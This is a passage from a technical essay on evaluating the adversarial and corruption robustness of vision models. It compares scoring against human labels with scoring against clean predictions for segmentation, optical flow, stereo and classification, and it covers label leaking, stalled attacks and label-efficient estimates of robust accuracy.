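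Mintun and colleagues therefore also asked people to rate masks from 1 to 10. SAM's masks received average ratings between 7 and 9. On some datasets SAM had a lower mIoU than RITM, an older model, but people still rated SAM's masks higher. SAM had a higher mIoU than RITM on 16 of 23 datasets when the researchers used its most confident mask, and on all 23 when they used whichever of its three masks best matched the annotation.

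*On the Robustness of Segment Anything* also scores the best match among the masks SAM returns. This avoids penalizing a harmless switch, but choosing the best match requires the annotation, which a running system doesn't have. If an attack leaves the correct mask among the three but gives it the lowest estimate, the score doesn't fall even though the system would use a different mask. A tester without labels could compare the attacked mask with all three clean masks and keep the highest IoU. This wouldn't penalize most switches between valid masks, but it would also accept a switch to a clean mask that was wrong.

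Switching from a mask of the whole person to a mask of the shirt can itself be a failure. A vehicle that has to steer around a pedestrian needs the outline of the whole person, and even a perfect mask of the shirt leaves out the legs.

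## Optical flow, stereo and depth: the case for the clean prediction as reference

Papers that score boxes and masks against the model's own clean output mostly do so for convenience or because earlier papers did. In optical flow, some researchers argue that the clean prediction is the better reference even when the true motion is known. The true motion is often known because a computer that renders a scene can also record how every point moved.

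The argument comes mainly from two papers. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, 2022) introduces an attack and a definition of robustness. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) presents a public benchmark built on the same definition.

### An attack and a benchmark without ground truth

The Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack (PCFA) adds a separate perturbation to each of the two frames from which a network estimates motion. The attacker picks a target, such as zero motion everywhere, and an optimizer searches for the perturbations that bring the prediction closest to it. An ℓ2 budget limits their combined size. Schmalfuss and colleagues scale this budget to an average change per pixel value, so a budget of 0.005 allows an average change of about 0.5% of the color range. A change of 5%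 was enough to erase the motion predicted by RAFT, a widely used flow network.

PCFA measures robustness as d(F′, F), the average endpoint error between the attacked flow prediction F′ and the clean prediction F. The measure doesn't involve the true flow T. The paper calls this error "adversarial robustness", although a higher value means a less robust network.

RobustSpring applies the same measure to corruptions. Oei and colleagues corrupt 2,000 test frames from Spring, a rendered video dataset with two side-by-side cameras. They use 20 corruptions, made up of three color changes, five kinds of blur, four kinds of noise, three losses of image quality (such as JPEG compression) and five weather effects. The effects fit the video, so raindrops follow paths through the 3D scene and look right from both cameras. Each corruption has one strength, tuned toward an SSIM of about 0.7, or 0.2 for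 noise. SSIM measures image similarity and is 1 for identical images. A network's main score is d(F′, F) averaged over the 20 corruptions, and its accuracy on the clean frames is a separate score.

### Accuracy and robustness as competing qualities

An error measured against the true flow mixes accuracy and robustness, two qualities that "likely hinder each other", according to Schmalfuss and colleagues. A network that is off by 5 pixels when attacked may have been off by 5 pixels before the attack, or may have had no error at all. The researchers therefore ranked five networks separately on accuracy and robustness, using KITTI and the animated film Sintel. RAFT and a related network, GMA, were accurate but easy to disturb, so choosing by clean accuracy alone would have meant picking one of the most vulnerable networks. SPyNet was the most robust and the least accurate.

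Oei and colleagues use an extreme case to show that robustness and accuracy need separate scores: "A model that always outputs the same value is as robust as inaccurate." Like the constant classifier described earlier, a program that reported zero motion for every video would get a perfect robustness score of 0.00.

A conflict between two qualities is a good reason to publish both, but it doesn't settle which reference to use for robustness. A tester who knows T can calculate the error that the attack added, d(F′, T) − d(F, T), which also excludes the error that was there before. The constant program would score zero on this measure too, and only the error under attack, d(F′, T), would show how inaccurate it is.

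The conflict is also less general than Oei and colleagues suggest. They write that an accurate model's output varies with any change of input, but this holds only if the true motion changes as well. Sensor noise doesn't change the true motion, so a network that is exactly right with and without the noise gives the same output both times and is perfectly stable. In their results, more accurate networks tended to be more robust to corruptions, though the trend was weak. Weather corruptions dominated the average, and the accurate networks' errors stayed close to the raindrops and snowflakes instead of spreading over the background.

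Part of the conflict in PCFA's ranking may come from the way it measures robustness. The ranking uses zero motion as the target, so a fully successful attack changes the output by exactly the amount of motion the network had predicted. A network that predicts less motion has less to lose. The paper's tables allow a rough estimate of this effect on KITTI:

- **RAFT.** One variant of the attack failed to change the output at all and left it 32.37 pixels from zero, so RAFT's clean predictions averaged 32.37 pixels of motion. A working variant brought them to within 3.76 pixels of zero. The output must therefore have changed by at least 28.6 pixels.
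- **SPyNet.** A single perturbation for all frames left the output 14.19 pixels from zero, and a similar one changed it by 2.25 pixels. SPyNet's clean predictions therefore averaged about 16 pixels. (The same sum for RAFT gives 32.05, close to the known value.) The attack on individual frames brought SPyNet to within 4.54 pixels of zero, so its output changed by at most about 21 pixels.

The attack erased most of the predicted motion in both networks, leaving 28% of SPyNet's and 12% of RAFT's. SPyNet was therefore somewhat more robust in proportion, but it looks much more robust because it also predicted half as much motion as RAFT before the attack. Since RAFT is the more accurate network, SPyNet had probably missed much of the real motion.

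However, the target does not fully explain SPyNet's stability. On Sintel, perturbations made to work on all frames changed its output by 2.05 pixels, compared with 8.44 for RAFT. In addition, the accuracy axis uses the official benchmark scores, while the robustness tests used networks that had not been fine-tuned on KITTI, so the two axes may describe differently trained versions of the same network.

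### The true motion of an altered frame

Schmalfuss and colleagues' other reason for leaving out the ground truth is that altering a pair of frames changes its true flow, and the new flow is generally unknown. This makes sense if optical flow means apparent motion in the image, as it does in their paper, because the perturbation is then part of what appears to move.

They concede that patches can be an exception. Ranjan and colleagues, who published the first attack on flow networks in 2019, pasted a colorful disc at the same place in both frames. Because the disc doesn't move, they set the true flow inside it to zero and could keep the original ground truth everywhere else. A disc 102 pixels across covers about 1.75% of a KITTI frame, so disagreement about its motion would hardly affect the average error. FlowBench, a 2025 benchmark that covers both attacks and corruptions, also scores flow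 predictions against ground truth.

Oei and colleagues define optical flow differently, as the true 3D motion of visible surfaces projected onto the image. By this definition, most of their corruptions leave the true flow unchanged, because effects such as noise and JPEG compression don't move anything in the scene. Oei and colleagues say snow, rain and elastic distortion make it unclear how the motion has changed. Frost and spatter might belong with these, since they cover parts of the scene, but the true flow would still be known for the other 15 of the 20 corruptions. For driving, they describe rain and snow as disturbances that a system should ignore. The desired output is then the motion of the street behind the rain, which is the ground truth of the clean frames.

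Leaving T out of the formula doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the correct answer has changed, a network that correctly changes its prediction loses points, like the classifier that correctly reads a replaced road sign. Oei and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly accurate method could score poorly under snow or elastic distortion.

The researchers also tested how much the moving particles affect the score. Rain altered about 90% of the image, but excluding the altered pixels changed the score by at most 5%. Snow altered about 60%, and excluding those pixels lowered the score by up to 25%. They conclude that the score mainly reflects errors in the background, which supports using it in bad weather. But the original ground truth still applies to the background, so a tester could exclude the same pixels and compare the rest with the true motion. Spring's test labels aren't public, but its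 organizers already use them to score clean predictions and could presumably score the corrupted ones too.

### Output change relative to input change

The measure also has a mathematical basis in Lipschitz continuity, which compares the change in a function's output with the change in its input. Write I and I′ for the clean and altered frames. For this pair, the ratio is

‖F′ − F‖ / ‖I′ − I‖.

A network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that the ratio of output change to input change never exceeds for any pair of inputs. If the constant is 2, an input change of size 1 can't change the output by more than 2. Calculating the constant exactly is impractical for large networks, but every attack gives a lower bound, because the constant is at least as large as any ratio the attack achieves. Schmalfuss and colleagues give this as a reason to measure robustness with attacks.

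This makes d(F′, F) a principled measure of stability, but not of correctness, since a function that gives the same output for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Oei and colleagues also leave out the denominator, arguing that tuning by SSIM has made the corruptions similar in size. The omission doesn't affect comparisons between two networks on one corruption, because both receive the same images. It does affect the average over 20 corruptions, because corruptions that are similar in size by SSIM can differ in size by the pixel difference in the formula.

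Figures from another benchmark, *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (Yi, Shi and colleagues, 2024), illustrate the possible effect. It corrupted real street images without matching the corruptions by SSIM. By its measure of pixel error, fog changed the images about five times as much as JPEG compression did. RAFT's output changed by 3.14 pixels under fog and 7.57 under JPEG compression, a factor of 2.4. Dividing each output change by the size of the image change would raise that factor to about 12.

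### What the two scores determine

By the triangle inequality used earlier for masks, output change and clean error together limit the true error under corruption:

|d(F′, F) − d(F, T)| ≤ d(F′, T) ≤ d(F′, F) + d(F, T).

The table applies it to four of the nine flow networks in RobustSpring. All figures are in pixels, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Network | Average output change | Clean error | Possible error under corruption |
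|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 2.96 | 0.36 | 2.60–3.32 |
| SPyNet | 4.29 | 4.16 | 0.13–8.45 |
| RAFT | 5.64 | 1.48 | 4.16–7.12 |
| FlowNet2 | 7.01 | 1.04 | 5.97–8.05 |

The calculation assumes that both scores cover the same frames and that the true motion of the clean scene is still the right answer. The clean errors come from an earlier paper on Spring. The output changes come from a 0.05% sample of the data, though Oei and colleagues found almost identical values with all of it.

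SPyNet's output changes less than RAFT's, but its error could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than RAFT's maximum, so the two scores can't show which network is more accurate under corruption. They do show that SEA-RAFT is more accurate than RAFT and FlowNet2, because its entire range lies below theirs. But this isn't a fair comparison of network designs, because Oei and colleagues' appendix lists a Spring-trained version of SEA-RAFT, even though they write that none of the models were fine-tuned on Spring.

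The network that is more stable under a particular corruption can be less accurate. Defocus blur changed SPyNet's output by 0.57 pixels and RAFT's by 1.03. Under the same assumptions, SPyNet's true error on the blurred frames was at least 3.59 pixels, while RAFT's was at most 2.51.

Output change does give an upper limit on the added error without any labels, because

d(F′, T) − d(F, T) ≤ d(F′, F).

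On average, the corruptions can't have added more than 2.96 pixels to SEA-RAFT's error or 5.64 to RAFT's. This limit is most useful when it is small. For example, brightening the frames changed SEA-RAFT's output by only 0.21 pixels, so it can't have added much error.

A similar argument limits the share of pixels with large errors. If a prediction under corruption is off by more than 2 pixels, either the clean prediction was off by more than 1 pixel or the corruption changed the prediction by more than 1 pixel. For SEA-RAFT, the first happens at 3.69% of pixels and the second at 17.52%, averaged over the corruptions. On average, then, at most about 21% of its predictions under corruption can be off by more than 2 pixels.

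### Stability and accuracy on the same frames

Yi and colleagues measured both output change and added error, so their results show where the true error falls within the possible range. They applied 20 corruptions at five strengths to 80 pairs of KITTI street images with known motion. The table gives their results for a version of RAFT that had not been trained on KITTI and had a clean error of 4.29 pixels, alongside the calculated range of possible errors.

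| Corruption | Output change | Possible error | Measured error | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 7.57 | 3.28–11.86 | 10.28 | 5.99 |
| Changed color saturation | 2.41 | 1.88–6.70 | 5.73 | 1.44 |
| Spatter on the lens | 18.59 | 14.30–22.88 | 21.49 | 17.20 |
| Fog | 3.14 | 1.15–7.43 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| One frame underexposed | 0.43 | 3.86–4.72 | 4.34 | 0.05 |

In the first four rows, between 60% and 93% of the output change was added error. We would expect this from a fairly accurate network, because if the clean prediction is almost right, nearly any large change moves it away from the truth.

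An inaccurate method's output can change without its error increasing much. DIS, an older method that doesn't use a neural network, had a clean error of 20.6 pixels. JPEG compression changed its output by 1.9 pixels, about a quarter of the change in RAFT's output, but its error under compression was 21.1 pixels, twice RAFT's. Averaged over all 20 corruptions, the output change was 3.8 pixels for DIS and 6.7 for RAFT, while the true error was about 22 pixels for DIS and 10 for RAFT. Gaussian blur reduced DIS's error by 0.4 pixels, although it changed the output by 1.6.

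The benchmark also provides good evidence for reporting robustness separately from clean accuracy. Fine-tuning SEA-RAFT on clean KITTI images reduced its clean error from 3.8 to 1.7 pixels, but in snow its output change rose from 14.0 to 43.6 pixels and its added error from 12.1 to 42.5. Both robustness measures show this failure, so the result does not favor the clean prediction as the reference.

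Combining the measures into one score can favor inaccurate networks. Yi and colleagues also divide output change by clean error, so a larger clean error lowers, and thus improves, the score. With the RobustSpring figures, this ratio is 1.0 for SPyNet and 8.2 for SEA-RAFT, although SEA-RAFT has both the smaller output change and the smaller clean error.

Their ranking by added error has a different weakness. They divide each method's added error by RAFT's for the same corruption, then average the ratios. Underexposure added only 0.05 pixels to RAFT's error, so the 6.7 pixels it added to DIS's error became a ratio of 134. As a result, DIS ranks last of three older methods, although it has the lowest average added error before this division, at 1.5 pixels.

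Sometimes only one of the references is available. Yi and colleagues also tested networks on videos from a handheld camera, for which nobody has the true flow, so they could report only output change. Oei and colleagues had no clean predictions when they checked their results against real noise, because the noisiest tenth of the KITTI images had no clean versions. They instead used the ground truth to compare each network's error on the noisy images with its error on the others. Relative to their clean error, the networks that had resisted noise on Spring mostly did so on KITTI too, which supports the benchmark. But a clean prediction requires a clean recording of the same moment, which rarely exists for real rain or fog.

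### Stereo and depth

A stereo network compares the images from two cameras and estimates disparity, the sideways shift of each point between them. Depth follows from the formula

depth = focal length × distance between the cameras / disparity.

Wong and colleagues attacked stereo networks in 2021 using repeated steps of the fast gradient sign method. RobustSpring tests stereo networks with corruptions and again uses the clean prediction as the reference. The table shows average absolute differences, in pixels of disparity, for four networks trained on the same synthetic dataset. The last column is again calculated.

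| Network | Average output change | Clean error | Possible error under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANet | 12.11 | 4.59 | 7.52–16.70 |
| ACVNet | 15.79 | 1.52 | 14.27–17.31 |
| RAFT-Stereo | 16.57 | 3.02 | 13.55–19.59 |
| LEAStereo | 21.90 | 3.88 | 18.02–25.78 |

GANet is the most stable of the four and the least accurate on clean images. Its range overlaps with those of ACVNet and RAFT-Stereo, so any of the three could be the most accurate under corruption. LEAStereo must be less accurate than GANet and ACVNet on average under corruption, but a few corruptions cause most of its output change. Gaussian noise shifted its disparities by 80.89 pixels, while brightening the images shifted them by only 1.27. LEAStereo is the second most stable of the four when ranked by median change across the corruptions.

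A disparity score also doesn't show how much the estimated distance changes. Suppose the focal length in pixels times the distance between the cameras in meters is 400. A pedestrian 20 meters away then has a disparity of 20 pixels, and one 80 meters away has a disparity of 5. If an attack reduces both disparities by 2 pixels, the first pedestrian appears to be about 22 meters away and the second about 133.

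Testers often divide a depth error by the true depth, so that an error of one meter counts for more at close range. If they use the clean prediction as the reference, they also divide by it instead of by the true depth. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 meters away, but the network's clean estimate is 40. An attack that raises the estimate to 44 meters changes it by 10% relative to the clean prediction, while the true error rises from 100% to 120%. An attack that lowers the estimate to 24 meters counts as a 40% change, four times as much damage, even though it reduces the true error from 20 meters to 4.

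## The label the attack aims at and the label that scores it

A robustness test uses a reference twice. The attacker needs one to decide which output to push the model away from, and the tester needs one to decide whether the model failed. A tester can choose the two references separately, though papers often discuss only one, as if they had to be the same.

| Attack pushes away from | Score compares with | Question the test answers |
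|---|---|---|
| Human label | Human label | How often is the model wrong when the attacker knows the right answer? |
| Clean prediction | Human label | How often is the model wrong when the attacker knows only the model's answer? |
| Clean prediction | Clean prediction | How often can an attacker change the answer, whether it was right or wrong? |
| Human label | Clean prediction | How often does an attacker who is looking for errors also change the answer? |

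The label used for scoring determines what the test measures, while the label used in the attack only affects how close the test comes to the worst case. The attack's label would not matter if the tester could try every perturbation within the budget. Attacking away from the human label while scoring against the model's clean prediction is the least useful combination. If the model is already wrong, pushing it away from the human label tends to leave the wrong answer in place, so the test may count a prediction as stable even though another attack would have changed it.

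*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that used the second combination. Attack programs in the untargeted track received only the image, but the defending classifiers earned points for correct answers. The organizers collected new images, labeled them with an existing classifier, and then checked the labels by hand.

An attacker without human labels can often use the model's predicted class instead without changing the measured robust accuracy. When the model classifies an image correctly, the predicted class matches the human label, so the two attacks are identical. A misclassified image already counts as a failure in a worst-case score, whichever label the attack uses.

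The claim that a real attacker has only the model's output is also not always true. Someone who wears a printed patch knows that they are a person, and someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign can read the sign. The claim is more convincing for an attacker who alters thousands of images automatically or wants to distort optical flow. Even then, it justifies using the model's output to build the attack, but not to score it.

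### Label leaking

Another reason to build attacks from predicted labels is that true labels can make the test unreliable. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on a mixture of clean ImageNet photographs and ones altered with the fast gradient sign method, then attacked it with the same method. The network correctly classified 76.6% of the clean test images and 88.7% of those attacked with a budget of 8 brightness steps.

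This effect is called label leaking. The attack computes its gradient from the true label, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. A single-step attack produces simple, predictable patterns, and a network that sees many of them during training can learn which label each one indicates. When the tester attacks the trained network in the same way, the network can use the added pattern to identify the true label.

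The gain of 12.1 points can only have come from images that the network had misclassified, which made up 23.4% of the test set. The attack therefore corrected at least half of the network's errors. Kurakin and colleagues point out that if accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy exceeds 1, the adversary is helping. Here the ratio is 1.16. Retention counts only images that are right both before and after the attack, so it can't exceed 1 and would not have shown the anomaly.

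The effect can also be too small to notice. When the researchers re-examined an older classifier of handwritten digits, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The attack caused far more errors than that, so accuracy still fell.

They recommend replacing the true label in one-step attacks with the model's predicted class or its full set of predicted probabilities. This changes how the tester builds the attack, not how the tester scores it. By the derivation above, using the predicted class changes the attack only on images the network gets wrong. That removes the help the network was getting but doesn't make the attack any stronger on images it gets right.

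*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack doesn't use true labels, and attributes it to training on one-step attacks. Using iterative attacks is a better safeguard than avoiding true labels. Kurakin and colleagues found that leaking disappeared with iterative attacks, which also exposed weaknesses unrelated to leaking. They trained another network on one-step attacks that push the image toward the class the model rates least likely. At a budget of 16 brightness levels, the network classified 73.9% of images correctly under the one-step attack but only 1.5% under the iterative version.

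Predicted labels also worked poorly for making training images. At a budget of 2 brightness steps, a network trained on attacks built from predicted labels was 43.2% accurate, compared with 40.7% for an undefended network. A network trained on attacks toward a random class was 73.0% accurate.

### Why an attack can stall at the clean image

*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) suggested using the full set of predicted probabilities. But if the attacker starts at the clean image and tries to move the output away from the clean output, the gradient is zero.

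This is easiest to see with squared distance. Write f(x) for the model's output on the clean image and r for the perturbation. The attacker wants to increase

L(r) = ‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖².

Its gradient is

∇L(r) = 2Jᵀ(f(x + r) − f(x)),

where the matrix J contains the derivatives of each output with respect to each pixel value. At r = 0 the difference in brackets is zero, so the gradient is zero however sensitive the model is.

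The same happens with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let pᵢ be the probability of class i on the clean image and qᵢ its probability on the perturbed one. Then

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), with gradient −Σ (pᵢ/qᵢ)∇qᵢ.

At the clean image, qᵢ = pᵢ, so every ratio is 1 and the gradient is −Σ∇qᵢ. This equals −∇Σqᵢ, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

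Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) give the general reason in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. A divergence is never negative and equals zero when the two outputs are the same, so it has a minimum at the clean image, and if it is smooth, its gradient there is zero. *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (2020) makes the same argument for cosine distance.

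With any of these objectives, the fast gradient sign method returns the clean image unchanged. Repeating the step doesn't help, because each repetition starts from the same point, where the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent usually avoids the problem by starting at a random point within the budget. The software library *Torchattacks* (2020) includes a one-step attack that uses part of the budget for a random move before computing the gradient.

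The random move can be tiny. In TRADES, Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 before looking for the perturbation that most changes the output. This is enough because a sign step uses only the sign of each gradient component, not its size.

Miyato and colleagues also show how to turn a random direction toward the one in which the output changes most. For a small perturbation r of the clean image, the divergence is approximately ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and the gradient is Hr. Multiplying a direction by H turns it toward the most sensitive direction. Suppose an image has two pixel values, and the curvature is 10 along the first and 1 along the second. A random direction of (0.6, 0.8) is 53 degrees from the more sensitive axis. One multiplication gives (6, 0.8), which is about 8 degrees from it. In their training experiments,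 one such step was enough for good results.

A random start can still send the attack the wrong way. In an idealized case, a two-class linear classifier labels an image "pedestrian" when its score w · x is positive. The attack adds a perturbation r to maximize the squared change in the score, (w · r)², whose gradient is 2(w · r)w. If the random start raises the score, every later step raises it further, and the classifier becomes more confident in the "pedestrian" label. Half of all random starts do this, so a test with one start per image would miss about half of the vulnerable images. With five independent starts, it would miss about 3%.

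An attack can also avoid the flat point by pushing the output toward something specific, as PCFA does with zero motion. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) picks a random direction in the output space and pushes the output that way before the main attack. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, this produced starting points that were 6.41 apart on average, compared with 0.38 for ordinary random starts.

### Hard and soft references

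The flat point arises because the attacker uses the full clean output as the reference. Using only the predicted class (a hard label) usually avoids it. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, measures how badly the model's probabilities q match a reference distribution t. Its gradient with respect to the class scores, which the model converts into probabilities, is q − t.

Suppose a photograph shows a truck, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "car", 0.4 to "truck" and 0.1 to "bus". Its prediction, "car", is wrong. The table lists all values in the order car, truck, bus.

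| Reference in the attack | t | q − t at the clean image | Effect of raising the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean probabilities | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0) | None |
| Predicted class, "car" | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | Less "car", more "truck" |
| Human label, "truck" | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, −0.6, 0.1) | More "car", less "truck" |

The predicted class gives the attacker a direction from the first step, although the gradient is very small if the model assigns that class a probability near 1.

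An attack that stalls makes any model look robust. If it returns every image unchanged, the score stays at its clean value with either reference, so switching to human labels wouldn't reveal the problem. The competition report by Kurakin and colleagues describes a similar failure called gradient masking, in which a defense leaves the attacker without a useful gradient but barely moves the decision boundaries. Here the stall comes from the tester's choice of objective rather than from the model. A tester can detect it by checking whether the attacked images differ from the clean ones, and rule it out by repeating the attack with the predicted class.

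### When the attack corrects a mistake

If the attacker pushes the truck image away from the predicted class, the prediction may change from "car" to "truck". This counts as a successful attack when scored against the clean prediction, but as a corrected error when scored against the human label. If the attacker instead pushes the image away from the human label, the model still predicts "car", with higher confidence.

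When a model misclassifies an image, it often ranks the correct class close behind the one it predicts. The network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on least-likely-class attacks ranked the correct class first on 77.6% of clean images and in its top five on 93.8%, so the correct class was among its next four guesses for 72% of its errors. Tao and colleagues found that changing a wrong prediction to the correct class succeeded more often than changing it to another chosen class. An attack that aims only to change a wrong prediction may therefore often produce the correct one.

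Their results also imply a limit on how many stable errors a model can have. They trained networks on attacked images and then perturbed the test images, within a budget of 8/255, either to cause errors or to correct them. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under harmful attack | Accuracy with helpful perturbations | Errors corrected | Most that can be stable errors |
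|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.08% | 51.98% | 96.92% | 81% | 3.08% of images |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.19% | 28.21% | 84.87% | 63% | 15.13% of images |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.23% | 22.03% | 71.95% | 47% | 28.05% of images |

If a perturbation within the budget corrects an error, that error isn't stable. On CIFAR-10, stability can therefore exceed robust accuracy by at most about three points, so the choice of reference would make little difference in a worst-case test. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the difference could be up to 28 points. Actual differences may be smaller, because some of the remaining errors could change to another wrong class, and a stronger search might correct more of them.

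TRADES penalizes any change from the clean prediction. In networks trained with it, Tao and colleagues could correct a smaller share of errors on CIFAR-10 (75%) and CIFAR-100 (60%), but a larger share on Tiny-ImageNet (52%). They attribute the Tiny-ImageNet result to too small a penalty. They consider resistance to helpful perturbations an advantage because it makes an evaluation harder to tamper with, but the model's mistakes remain.

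*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) avoided the conflict by using only images that the target models classified correctly, 15 for each of 1,000 classes. The contest didn't limit how much an attack could change an image, so in the final round people also judged whether each successful attack had preserved the original image's meaning.

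## Estimating robust accuracy with few human labels

A tester with unlabeled footage can measure how often predictions stay the same, but not how many of the unchanged predictions are wrong. The simplest solution would be to treat stability as evidence that a prediction is right. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested this idea by altering each image in six mild ways: a 2° rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, light blur and JPEG compression. Half of their consistency score is the share of alterations that leave the predicted class unchanged. The other half is lower the more the alterations change the model's confidence, in either direction.

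They compared this score with the model's confidence on the clean image, which is the probability it assigns to its top class. The table shows how well each separates correct from wrong predictions, measured by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would give 0.5.

| Models | Evaluations | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of consistency |
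|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, only the last layer retrained | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers, only the last layer retrained | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| A mixed collection of 13 models | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Small ensembles | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 |

Consistency did worse in every family across the 201 evaluations. For the first group it also took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Among predictions made with at least 90% confidence, the share of unchanged answers was no better than guessing, at 0.508.

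An inequality explains why consistency adds so little. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Let γ be the margin, the lead of the top score over the second, and let Δ be the list of changes that an alteration makes to all the scores. If the alteration changes the predicted class, then

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖₂.

Suppose "car" scores 5 and "truck" scores 3, so the margin is 2. The smallest change that makes the scores equal lowers "car" by 1 and raises "truck" by 1, and its length is √(1² + 1²) = √2. Whether a prediction changes therefore depends on the margin, which can be calculated from the clean output, and on how far the scores move. When Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins, how far the scores moved barely distinguished right from wrong predictions (AUROC 0.515).

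Many errors were stable on OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans. A ResNet-18 classified 62.9% of the scans correctly, but an average alteration left 91.3% of its predictions unchanged. At least 28.4% of the scans must therefore have had a wrong prediction that stayed the same. (The rotation had no effect on these tiny images. Without it, the minimum is 26.7%.)

Part of the cause was a difference in class frequencies. Scans with drusen, deposits in the eye, made up 8% of the training data but a quarter of the test set. The network recognized only 12% of them, and its mistakes on them were as stable as its other predictions. Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the bird and cat images from the training data. The network then recognized only 9% of birds and cats, but its predictions for them stayed the same 82% of the time. A driving dataset with very few wheelchair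 users could plausibly cause the same kind of error, and a stability test would not detect it.

### What stability is good for without labels

Consistency is more useful when an attack has made the model's confidence misleading. Under projected gradient descent with a budget of 2/255, consistency separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. Confidence scored below 0.5 because the attack usually made the model more confident in its wrong answer than it had been on clean images. Blurring or compressing an attacked image partly undoes the perturbation, so the prediction often changes again, and a running system can use that change to flag a possible attack.

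An attacker who knows about the alarm can avoid it, but then changes fewer predictions. Kalita and Singh modified the attack to favor predictions that stay the same under the six alterations. At a budget of 4/255, the AUROC of the alarm fell from 0.81 to 0.09, and the share of attacks that changed the prediction fell from 98% to 6%. They tried only one attack of this kind, on four networks, so a better one may exist.

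A vehicle that runs several perception models can compare their outputs instead. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) matched the boxes from a detector with the masks from a segmentation model on 1,000 driving images. A box and a mask match if they overlap enough and have the same class. The consistency score is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of boxes and masks. For example, 10 boxes, 8 masks and 6 matches give a score of 12/18, or 0.67. Attacks with a budget of 16/255 lowered the score enough to be detected with an AUROC above 0.85 for all 30 pairs of models, and above 0.95 for most pairs. But if both models miss a pedestrian, there is no box or mask to count, so the score doesn't reflect the error.

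Regression testing is another sound use. Before releasing a new version of a model, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same unlabeled recordings and find the frames where the outputs differ. Someone still has to review those frames, because a difference may be an improvement. This comparison misses mistakes that both versions make.

The margin inequality also lets a tester predict stability from a single run. The tester alters a set of unlabeled images, records the largest value of √2‖Δ‖₂ for each one, and sets a threshold that about 5% of these values exceed. A new image passes if its margin is above the threshold. If the new images come from the same source as the unlabeled set, at most 5% of them will both pass and change class under any of the alterations. The highest such rate in 84 evaluations was 0.3%. The rule is conservative, with only 23% of images passing on average.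 It covers the six mild alterations but not attacks.

### Labeling a sample of stable predictions

For a classifier, robust accuracy is stability times the share of stable predictions that are right:

R = S × P(right given stable).

The tester can measure S without labels and needs labels for only a random sample of stable inputs to estimate the other factor. The tester attacks every image, keeps those whose predictions didn't change, draws a random sample of them and has people label the clean versions without seeing the model's answers.

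Suppose a test on 10,000 images gives S = 80%, and people label 400 of the 8,000 stable images. If the model is right on 340 of the 400, or 85%, the estimate of R is 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%. Its approximate 95% interval is

0.80 × (0.85 ± 1.96 √(0.85 × 0.15/400)),

or 65–71%. This treats S as exact, which does little harm here because S comes from 10,000 images. If it came from only 1,000, the interval would widen to about 64–72%.

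Labeling 400 images from the whole test set and counting how many predictions are right and stable would give a wider interval, 68% ± 4.6 points. Matching the precision of the stable sample would take about 1,070 labels. Sampling only stable images requires fewer labels because unstable images count as failures whatever their true labels are.

Comparing two models can take even fewer labels. If both models are unstable on an image, it adds nothing to either score. If both are stable and give the same answer, it affects both scores equally. The difference in R therefore depends only on images where exactly one model is stable, or where both are stable but give different answers. The tester can draw the whole labeled sample from these images.

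A weak attack still makes the estimate of R too high, just as it does in a fully labeled test.

### Why detectors need fully annotated frames

Annotators who check a sample of predicted boxes can estimate how many boxes are wrong, but not how many objects the detector missed. In the earlier example of a scene set containing 100 people, the detector drew 80 boxes, 10 of them false. An annotator who checked all 80 would find the 10 false boxes but none of the 30 people the detector missed.

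The tester therefore has to sample frames and ask annotators to mark every relevant object in them, without showing them the detector's boxes. The tester then runs the detector on the clean and attacked versions of those frames. Its recall under attack is the share of annotated people it finds in the attacked versions. The detector often misses people in the same frame together, as in a dark scene, so the uncertainty depends more on the number of frames than on the number of people. The tester can account for this by resampling whole frames when computing the confidence interval.

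Random frames may contain few pedestrians, so the tester can choose frames from busy crossings ten times as often as others if each counts one tenth as much in the result. But choosing only frames where the detector found a pedestrian would leave out the frames where it missed every pedestrian.

### References from other models, simulators and corrected drafts

A stronger model's answers on the clean images are a tempting substitute for human labels. The score is then the share of predictions that are stable and match that reference model. It differs from R by

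P(stable, wrong, same answer as the reference) − P(stable, right, reference wrong).

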